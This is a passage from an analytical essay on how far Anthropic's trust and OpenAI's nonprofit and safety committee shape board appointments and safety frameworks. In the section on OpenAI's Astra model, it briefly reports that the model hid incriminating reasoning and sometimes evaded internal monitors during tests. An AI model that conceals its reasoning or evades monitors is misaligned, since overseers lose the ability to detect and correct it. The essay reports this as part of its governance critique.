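Critics have suspected since at least 2024 that the Trust cannot do anything Anthropic's stockholders dislike. Their argument starts from the stockholders' power to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, on terms Anthropic was slow to disclose, and relies less on the absence of a public veto. Anticipatory compliance could also come from the trustees, who may never use powers they know they can lose. Stockholders could then control the Trust without ever overriding it.

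The critics also ask why Anthropic has kept the trust agreement private. If the terms were strong, publishing them would be good advertising with little downside, so the secrecy suggests that they are weak. This inference is fair but not powerful, because lawyers often advise clients to publish nothing they don't have to, and the agreement might contain something embarrassing that has no bearing on model releases. Some of the critics' original worry is out of date, because the newer charter has no clause letting other shareholders override the Trust.

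They also argue that Amazon and Google would not have put billions of dollars into a company whose trustees might wreck the investment. But investors often accept a small chance of losing everything if the likely return is high enough. Amazon and Google may also have judged, perhaps correctly, that the trustees would never do it. Neither company can vote the Trust away by itself. According to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the offering, in shares that carry no vote on general matters.

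Money can still limit what trustees are willing to ask for. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Several of its suppliers are also shareholders and have contractual rights over when it can draw on financing, although Zinner cautions that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. A trustee who wanted to hold back a profitable model for six months would have to explain how the company would pay its bills. But the offering brought in about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic can afford a delay better now than at any time since it created the Trust.

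The trustees might also have the power to object but rarely see a reason to. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members in October were Shah, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs should be able to tell a good experiment from a bad one, but none of the four made a career of testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, so they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a safety result should worry them.

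Defenders of the Trust reply that it was always meant to work through quiet consultation, which is consistent with what Anthropic has written. The lawyers' account of the design, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, describes advance notice, consultation and a close working relationship with the company. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, Anthropic described the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. Kahn (2026) likewise reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that trustees advise leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society.

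At other times the company has promised more than advice. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, Anthropic credited the Trust with "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". When it first explained the Trust, it also wrote of making directors accountable at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. The trustees' advice can act as a check only if management fears losing directors for ignoring it.

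The defenders' reply explains why there has been no public veto, but it also means that the absence of one is not evidence that the Trust works. From outside, a trust that works entirely through friendly meetings looks the same as one whose friendly meetings accomplish nothing. Critics therefore can't prove that the Trust is weak from the absence of a veto. But anyone who cites the Trust as a reason to feel safe about Anthropic's models needs positive evidence that it changes decisions, and so far the only such evidence is the Mythos remark.

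Cuéllar's move to Anthropic complicates the defenders' case. In August 2026, about seven months after joining the Trust, he left it to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Kahn notes that trustees are independent of management and investors, and there is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper. Anthropic may have hired him because trustees and executives had worked closely and come to know each other's abilities. But if trustees can expect to be considered for senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to avoid a bitter fight with the people who make those appointments. One case does not establish a pattern, though a second would be more worrying.

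Taken together, the case for outright powerlessness looks too strong and the case for quiet effectiveness has almost nothing under it.

### Why the Pentagon dispute cannot settle it

People who believe in Anthropic's safeguards often point to costly decisions that an ordinary company might not have made. In February 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors.

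The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up a lot for a principle. We can learn almost nothing about the Trust from it, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly defended the restrictions and announced the refusal himself. He would presumably have wanted to refuse regardless of how strong the Trust was, or whether it existed.

Suppose Anthropic would have refused with a probability of 90% if the Trust were strong, and 88% if it were weak. Learning of the refusal would then raise the chance that the Trust is strong from 50% to about 50.6%. The change is small because the two probabilities are close. A refusal that meant giving up ten times as much would be just as uninformative if management favoured it just as firmly.

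The Trust could still have mattered in the background. Investors who stood to lose government business might have pressed the board to give in, and a board that investors did not fully control could more easily ignore them. That influence would be real but leave no trace of an intervention. However, the company's status as a public benefit corporation also protected the founders, and the Trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board. Showing that the Trust made the difference would require evidence that investors pushed for a deal and that the board would have agreed without the trustees or their directors.

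The limited release of Mythos has the same weakness as a test, and so does any other cautious step that Anthropic's managers proudly announce. A more useful test would be a case where the Trust and the managers wanted different things. Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing suggests where they might. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most advanced AI on its own, because it wants most such measures to apply across the industry, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. If the company nevertheless held back a model for several months while its rivals released theirs, and we learned that Amodei had argued against waiting, the founders' convictions could not explain the delay.

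## Are the directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust evidence of independence?

Choosing directors is the most visible part of the Trust's work. Since 2024 the trustees have put three people on Anthropic's board, and very probably a fourth. All four had led a large company or run its finances, none had made a career in AI safety, and nobody has reported that Anthropic's management objected to any of them. The trustees clearly use their right to elect directors, but it is much less clear that they pick people whom management would not have picked.

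### Four appointments in two years

Jay Kreps joined the board on May 29, 2024. He co-founded and ran Confluent, which sells software for moving data between a business's systems. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* reports that the Trust chose him and that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. Muehlhauser was the only outside director who worked on AI risk.

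At least one reader of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay from 2024, suspected that Anthropic had rushed to announce Kreps's appointment in response. But the appointment could not have resolved the essay's doubts about the Trust's power, because there was no sign that trustees and stockholders had wanted different people.

Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, two years after stepping down as its co-chief executive. The Verge Today quotes him as saying he joined because he believed in Anthropic's approach to developing AI. KSL reports that he is now the lead independent director. Companies often create that post when an executive chairs the board, and Anthropic names its president, Daniela Amodei, as chair in its October filing.

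Chris Liddell joined the board on February 13, 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Anthropic did not say who chose him, although it said the Trust had chosen three other directors. loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had chosen Liddell, assuming that common stockholders had elected Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, and that preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

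Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, at first made the same inference about Liddell. He then decided that Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei as the Trust's appointee. If he is right, the Trust's majority included the company's president. The first reading is more natural, because the founders could presumably have elected her without the Trust's help, but it remains an inference.

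Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board on April 14, 2026. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The table below counts Liddell as one of them.

| Date | Change | Trust's directors | Other directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29, 2024 | Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 2 | 3 |
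| February 13, 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 14, 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |

The last two appointments fit Anthropic's promises well. In 2023 the company said the Trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. According to Zinner, the Trust gained the right to fill four seats in February 2026. The trustees had filled all four by mid-April, more than a year before the deadline.

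The earlier steps are harder to check because Anthropic tied them to time and fundraising. The Information reported early on that the Trust had one of five board seats, rising to three at an unspecified date. The board had only four members for a year after Muehlhauser left, but it is not clear whether the Trust or the stockholders were slow to fill the fifth seat.

### How one resignation removed the majority

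Kreps announced on LinkedIn on May 22, 2026 that he had stepped down after what he called two exciting years. His departure ended the Trust's majority after 38 days. There is no public sign of a quarrel, but loops's presumption that he had a conflict of interest is also a guess.

Anthropic writes in its prospectus that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members". That count includes empty seats, but only sitting directors can vote. A full board can split four to three in the Trust's favour. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, that split becomes three to three, and under the September 2026 charter Dario Amodei would normally break the tie.

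The tie-break prevents the Trust's directors from blocking what management wants, as half a board normally could. On most boards, a tied motion fails. Suppose management asks the board to approve weaker safeguards and three of the six directors vote against. Under the usual rule they would stop the change, but if the chief executive can break the tie, it passes. If the same three directors propose delaying a model, they lose under either rule.

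Even with every seat full, the Trust's majority of one is a reliable safeguard only if its four directors are all present, free of conflicts and in agreement. If Narasimhan had to sit out a vote on a contract with Novartis, for example, the board would again be split three against three. Directors need not vote in blocs, though. Razavi might side with the Trust's directors on a safety question, or Hastings might side with the Amodeis.

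Anthropic had apparently not filled the seat by early December, and its *Announcements* showed no new director among the latest entries on November 11. The Trust's directors would therefore have lacked a majority when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable models, on November 9. There is no evidence that they wanted to stop the release. It is less certain that the tie-break still applied, because loops was describing the September charter and expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the sale of shares closed.

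The long vacancy suggests that the trustees saw no urgent need for a majority. If they had expected a dispute in which they would need the votes, they would have filled the seat sooner, perhaps by appointing somebody for a few months while they looked for a permanent director. The delay may also have had practical causes, since few people are qualified, free of conflicts and willing to join the board of a company about to go public, and the Trust itself was short of members for much of the year.

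The delay may also have reduced the trustees' freedom of choice. Until the offering closed on November 20, the Trust could, as far as outsiders know, fill any of its four seats alone. Under the new rules, either the employees or the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, must approve the choice for one of those seats. If that is the empty seat, the trustees now need someone else's approval to fill it.

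Delaware law requires a company's board to approve changes to its charter. The Trust therefore almost certainly had no majority on the board that approved these rules and the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. Delaware law also generally gives a class of stock its own vote on changes that damage its special rights, so the trustees probably had to agree to the new limit on their fourth seat. They may have thought the limit reasonable, or accepted it in exchange for something else. Knowing their reasons would tell us more about their independence than any of the four appointments does, because the founders gained power from these changes and the Trust seems to have lost some.

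### Would management have picked the same people?

Anthropic's managers had good reasons to want all four directors. Anthropic sells AI to businesses, and Kreps, for example, had built a company that sells them data software. When he joined, he looked forward to working with Anthropic's leaders and the Trust as they expanded the business and raised standards for responsible deployment.

Liddell joined the board nine months before Anthropic went public, and he had run the finances of some very large listed companies. He also joined in the month of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, when his experience in Trump's White House must have looked especially useful. Narasimhan knows a market that Anthropic wants to serve, and the company pointed out that he shared its belief in AI's potential for health care.

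Daniela Amodei's public comments on new directors don't show whether management helped to choose them. She called Liddell's kind of judgement and experience "exactly what we seek on our board". The "we" could mean that management helped to find him, but companies routinely use the word in press releases, and executives praise new directors whoever chose them. She also welcomed Narasimhan warmly, but she would have done so in public even if she had opposed his appointment.

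Anthropic would answer that a well-designed trust should lead trustees and founders to agree on directors. When Narasimhan joined, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said the Trust's role was to appoint directors who would responsibly balance Anthropic's commitments to stockholders and to its mission. Narasimhan, who has spent years getting medicines to patients safely, is a sensible choice for that job. If the founders and the trustees both want capable, responsible directors, they will often choose the same people.

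Critics look at who chose the trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Nobody has published a shortlist, the name of a rejected candidate, or management's preferences for any seat. The four appointments are therefore equally consistent with the Trust having changed who was chosen and with it having approved management's suggestions.

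The directors' backgrounds are some evidence that they could stand up to management. Hastings is a billionaire, and Narasimhan runs one of the world's biggest drug companies, so neither needs Anthropic's approval for his income or reputation. The Trust can also keep the founders from voting them out. These are good conditions for independence, but ordinary companies also recruit rich and successful directors, many of whom rarely oppose the chief executive.

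### Does it matter that they are not AI safety specialists?

Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, two of the first five trustees, had worked on AI risk. Both had left long before August 2026, when Kingston worried that their successors could represent concerns about foreign policy and the economy much better than concerns about losing control of AI. In its prospectus, Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends the trustees to have, but none of the four trustees serving in late October had made a career in that field.

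This doesn't show that the trustees or directors lack independence. Coming from another industry could even help, because AI safety is a small field and specialists are more likely to know Anthropic's founders or share their assumptions. A career is also an imperfect guide to someone's views. Kingston noted that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

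Expertise matters more for knowing when to object. Dario Amodei spent years researching AI safety before he ran Anthropic. If he tells the board that a worrying test result has a harmless explanation, directors from software, finance and medicine will struggle to tell whether he is right. They can hire outside experts or ask for a second test, but first they have to suspect that something is wrong.

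The same difficulty affects the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. No executive sits on it, and if Liddell is the Trust's choice, the trustees chose both members. That is a better arrangement than OpenAI's first safety committee in 2024, which included Altman and five senior employees. It suggests that Anthropic wanted outsiders to examine its risks, or at least wanted investors to see outsiders doing so.

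Narasimhan's experience with drug approval is relevant to safety decisions. Novartis cannot sell a medicine until regulators have reviewed the evidence that it is safe, and he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He knows how a company behaves when a product worth billions has a doubtful test result. But he has always represented the applicant, while regulators decided whether the evidence was good enough. Liddell has worked on modernising government technology and managing large organisations, which should help him judge whether a safety procedure exists and whether people follow it. Neither man has a background in testing AI models.

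The committee is also new in its present form. Both members joined the board in 2026 and could not have served on the committee together before April 14. Its membership shows that the Trust's directors are well placed to receive information about safety. Public accounts do not describe any decision the committee has changed, so they do not show whether the directors have used that information to make management do anything differently.

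### The trustees who make the choices

The trustees have changed even more than the board. Of the five who started in 2023, only Shah remained by the end of January 2026. Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, left that month. Anthropic wrote that they had "concluded their terms". Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, so either the two chose to leave or their colleagues chose not to keep them, and neither side has said which. Bahl and Robinson both praised Anthropic's leaders as they left.

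In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic". That could mean the trustees only tell the company once they have decided, or that they discuss candidates at length and management can talk them out of one. The trustees have the final vote, but they are supposed to be able to remove the company's directors, so they would look more independent if they chose new trustees without the company's advice. However, trustees need to work with the company every week, and asking its leaders about a candidate might reveal a conflict of interest that nobody else would have noticed.

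The January departures left three trustees: Shah, Richard Fontaine and the newly arrived Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. They were the only trustees when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board. Bahl and Robinson may have helped start the search for Liddell, since he joined only about three weeks after they left. But by then, if a simple majority was enough, two trustees could choose who held the deciding seats on Anthropic's board.

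One of the three, Cuéllar, then went to work for management. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reported the move on August 4, as the company dealt with the Pentagon's blacklist and disputes over export controls. In January he had been planning to return to Stanford University in July to run two academic programmes, so he probably did not join the Trust with the Anthropic job already arranged.

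The date he and the company first discussed the job matters more than the date he took it. If they started in the summer, after he had helped to appoint Narasimhan, the move is weak evidence about that choice. If they started before April 14, one of three people choosing directors to supervise Anthropic's executives was hoping to become one of those executives. There is no evidence that this happened, but nobody has published the dates that could easily rule it out.

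Bernanke joined the Trust on July 9, shortly before Cuéllar left. He had led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel prize for his research on banks. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust appointed him. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that trustees are paid only for their time. Bernanke has little to gain from pleasing Anthropic, and the financial press would report it if he resigned in protest, which gives him some power that the charter doesn't mention.

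Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed on October 21. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped its members get access to leading models, including Claude. Harvard had announced on October 1 that he was leaving that role, but he stayed on a faculty committee on generative AI, so he still has a small part in how one of Anthropic's customers uses its products. This is a minor conflict at most. He had arranged access to several companies' models, so he has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, and the most awkward part of the connection ended when he left the adviser role.

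Kahn reports that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That quality is useful in a trustee, but it was easy for her to praise before he had disagreed with Anthropic. His arrival brought the Trust to four members, with Cuéllar's old seat still open, so in late October both the Trust and the board had a vacancy.

### An appointment that management opposed

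The trustees are not known to have appointed or removed a director over management's objections, which would be the best evidence of independence. Kreps resigned, apparently by his own choice, and the Trust has not publicly removed anyone.

A contested appointment would be strong evidence of independence only if it met two conditions. First, management's objection would have to be on record before the decision, because executives might later claim to have opposed a director who turned out to be unpopular with investors. Second, the objection would have to concern something that could affect the board's decisions about models. If the Amodeis preferred one retired technology executive and the trustees chose another, the trustees would have shown that they can refuse management's choice, but the board might have made the same decisions either way.

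Removing a director would be stronger evidence of independence than appointing one, since it would antagonize the director and invite questions from shareholders. It would be stronger still if the director had just helped management win a vote on safety. The trustees might also refuse a candidate management had proposed, which could matter just as much but would normally leave no public trace. Outsiders who see only the appointments will therefore miss some of the Trust's influence, if it has any.

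A future appointment may be easier to interpret. If the nominating committee objects to the trustees' choice for the seat that is now subject to approval, thousands of people will learn through the employees' vote that the Trust and the committee disagreed, and about whom. The rule weakens the Trust, but it also makes such disputes much harder to keep private.

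## Did the nonprofit or the Trust shape the companies' safety frameworks?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare them and see which promises changed and when. During 2026, Anthropic's Trust gained a larger role in the company's framework. OpenAI's management can rewrite the company's framework without the SSC's consent. In their published texts, neither company says that OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's Trust asked for a change or opposed one.

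### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on September 19, 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safety and security measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels, and version 2.2 of the policy (2025) restates that promise. The company sorted these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models.

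By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The table below draws mainly on the changelog in version 3.4 (2026) and leaves out version 3.3, which mostly revised a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped | The Trust's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a duty to argue that models are well short of dangerous thresholds | Some testing intervals, from three months to six; several fixed testing methods | The board consults it on changes to the policy |
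| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | No change listed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing listed | Protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders | No change listed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public safety roadmaps and risk reports | The promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Must approve certain risk reports |
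| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Nothing listed | No change listed |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | The Trust's new powers | Nothing listed | May request outside review; approves the reviewers; receives regular briefings |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | A duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all those with regular clearance | No change listed |

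Before 2026, Anthropic mostly loosened technical rules and gave technical reasons. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the old deadline had made teams sacrifice the quality of tests for frequency. The reason is plausible, but the change also made it easier for Anthropic to follow a rule it had just broken.

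Version 3.0 went much further and removed the policy's central promise. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

It kept some narrower promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions or delay its model until it can.

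In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its definition of "highly capable", choosing the interpretation less demanding of the company. A model still qualifies if it can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, but not just because it dramatically speeds up AI research, if other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. This interpretation also narrows the circumstances in which its remaining promises to delay apply.

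### What the trustees can now do

The Trust ordinarily learns of a decision after management has made it. Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and deployment may continue. They then send the report and their decision to the board and the Trust.

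In one case, however, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This applies when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses that term for the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also highlights this requirement as a special commitment to oversight.

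This is the closest thing to a veto over models that Anthropic has published for the trustees. The charter only gives them the right to choose directors, so their approval power depends on a company policy that the board can change after consulting them. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls in interpreting the policy, presumably including what counts as a "major role". The approval requirement covers the periodic risk reports, but the policy does not mention the Trust's approval for the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes when it releases a much more capable model between reports.

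Outsiders should be able to tell when Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval, because a report that relies on marginal risk must explain how comparisons with competitors affected the decision. A refusal would be harder to see, because management might rewrite the report until the trustees accepted it, and the public would read only the final text.

The April 2026 powers address another weakness, the trustees' dependence on Anthropic's staff for technical judgement. The trustees can now require Anthropic to arrange an outside review of any risk report. Anthropic must get the trustees' approval for the reviewers, but only has to consult the board about them. Reviewers must have experience of testing dangerous capabilities, and they cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. A trustee who is a diplomat or an economist could use such a review to find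 out whether a reassuring result rests on a bad test.

The reviews may come too late to inform the trustees' decision, because reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the trustees decide and may later require this. Reviews that the trustees request may also stay private, so the trustees could request them often without the public knowing.

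Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy. Anthropic promises the board quarterly updates on those reports but makes no such promise to the Trust.

### Who asked for the new powers?

Anthropic has not said whether the trustees prompted version 3.2. Its announcement lists the powers but does not explain how they came about. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had explained that version 3.1 clarified two passages that readers had found unclear. Since it was willing to credit outsiders with prompting that revision, its silence about the trustees is slightly stronger evidence that they did not prompt this one. But Anthropic may regard its talks with the trustees as confidential, unlike public comments.

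The policy's procedure also makes the trustees' influence hard to see. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. If a trustee suggested a change and persuaded management to propose it, the official record would show it as management's proposal.

The dates fit the idea that the Trust's growing power helped. Version 3.2 took effect 15 days after Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority of the board. Those directors, or the trustees themselves, may have asked for better information once they had the votes to insist on it.

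But Anthropic had its own reasons to strengthen the Trust. It had just dropped its most important safety promise and was months away from selling shares to the public, so a stronger Trust would have reassured critics and employees. Management could also have decided in February to expand the Trust's role and needed two months to work out the details. The new powers could therefore have come from the trustees' influence or from a plan that management would have carried out anyway.

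### How OpenAI changes its framework

The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI says the team still exists despite the 2026 reorganisation.

The second version, from April 15, 2025, tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

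OpenAI tightened some parts of the framework in this version, making AI self-improvement its own category and introducing written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. It loosened or removed other parts when it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, and gave safety drills less priority. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the result as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

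*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, accepts part of that. Its author found the new version better organised and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the author thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI's management controls changes to the company's framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he names, decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports. The board may reverse management's decisions, but a change can take effect without a vote by any director. At Anthropic, the board must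 approve a change first.

The text predates the October 2025 restructuring, so it refers to a single OpenAI board when there are now two. It also omits the SSC's power under the agreements with the attorneys general to require safeguards or stop a release. The committee could use that power to resist a weak framework indirectly, by letting management adopt the framework and then blocking the release of each model that met only its requirements.

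Anthropic must consult its Trust about the rules in its safety framework, but the trustees can seldom stop a model's release. OpenAI's framework does not require management to consult the Safety and Security Committee before changing the rules, although the committee can stop a release.

### A second framework, written for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

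Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* a watered-down version of the old framework. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the new one, so the critics infer that the company is less committed to promises it left out. The new framework describes its highest cyber tier in nearly the same words as the old one's "Critical" level, but it omits the old requirement to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

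Calling the newer framework "watered-down" is only partly fair, because it covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier, although OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

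OpenAI openly attributes that return to new law, which is the obvious explanation. Legislators' effect on OpenAI's written safety rules is better documented than the nonprofit's. The SSC's role in the new framework is also modest. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, and the company will present important ones to the SSC "for oversight", but it does not promise to do so before they take effect or to get the committee's approval.

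### Astra and the missing rules

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Preparedness Framework listed no safeguards for a "Critical" model, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year. That promise did not require a new version, so OpenAI may have reviewed the framework and found nothing to change.

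On August 18, 2026, while still assessing Astra's cyber capability, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI confirmed Astra's critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, still under the April 2025 version of the framework.

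OpenAI did specify safeguards, but in announcements. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the systems where Astra runs, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of its reasoning and actions, and an alignment test that Astra must pass before internal use. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures are expensive, and they may be better than any the company could have specified in 2025.

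Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on what "halt further development" means. Many Astra workloads stopped in August, but some training and testing continued in environments that met the new security requirements. A defender could argue that OpenAI had specified adequate standards for that work, so the halt no longer applied to it. The framework has no rule about where the company must write such standards down. The critics answer that OpenAI improvised the measures when it needed them, although the framework was meant to settle them beforehand.

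The critics' argument is stronger. A company that writes its standard while a finished model is waiting has a strong reason to write one that the model can meet. An independent body could also have questioned OpenAI's partial reliance on reading Astra's reasoning, since OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating thoughts and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

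The SSC could have overruled OpenAI's leaders when they accepted that remaining risk. Neither the safety overview nor the company's earlier announcements about Astra mention the committee, so they don't show what part, if any, it played in setting these standards.

OpenAI had apparently not published a revised framework by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, explains how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and protects against misuse after release.

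### Two promises that rivals' behaviour can now weaken

Both companies have changed a safety promise because competitors might behave badly. In April 2025, OpenAI said it could lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer.

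Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its promise that, regardless of what others did, it would hold back inadequately protected models. This was a larger change than OpenAI's, because OpenAI kept its ordinary requirements and added an exception.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What became looser | The promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Required safeguards, which OpenAI may lower if a rival's are weaker |
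| Who decides such a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or his delegate decides |
| What the mission-holder could do | Advise, persuade its directors or replace them | Demand reports; reverse the decision through the board |
| New condition | The board and the Trust approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk | OpenAI announces the change and stays above the rival's standard |
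| Evidence of the mission-holder's influence | Compatible | Silent |

Anthropic's trustees had more leverage than consultation alone would have given them. Depending on when in February the board voted, the Trust had probably chosen either two of the board's five directors or three of its six. If it had chosen three of six, those three could have stopped the rewrite by voting together to force a tie, unless the chief executive could already break ties. The Trust also gained the right to fill a fourth seat that month, so it could soon have had a board majority willing to restore the promise.

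But the Trust had only three members to advise on the policy's biggest change, and none was an AI safety specialist.

OpenAI's nonprofit was legally better placed in April 2025 because its board still governed the whole organisation and could have removed the clause. The SSC could also delay a release, as OpenAI (2025) had repeated two months earlier. However, the directors had recently proposed giving up the nonprofit's control altogether, so they were perhaps unlikely to fight over one clause about competitors.

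Competition is the best-supported explanation in both cases because both companies give it themselves. Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model would raise the overall risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

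New laws explain less about these safety frameworks. OpenAI later wrote a framework for California and European rules, but those rules did not yet apply in April 2025. Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

Anthropic changed its safety framework partly because of better evidence. The company had found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and it now asks for a convincing argument that a model is safe. That finding justifies changing how Anthropic measures safety, but it does not explain why the company stopped promising to wait until it had reached a safe level.

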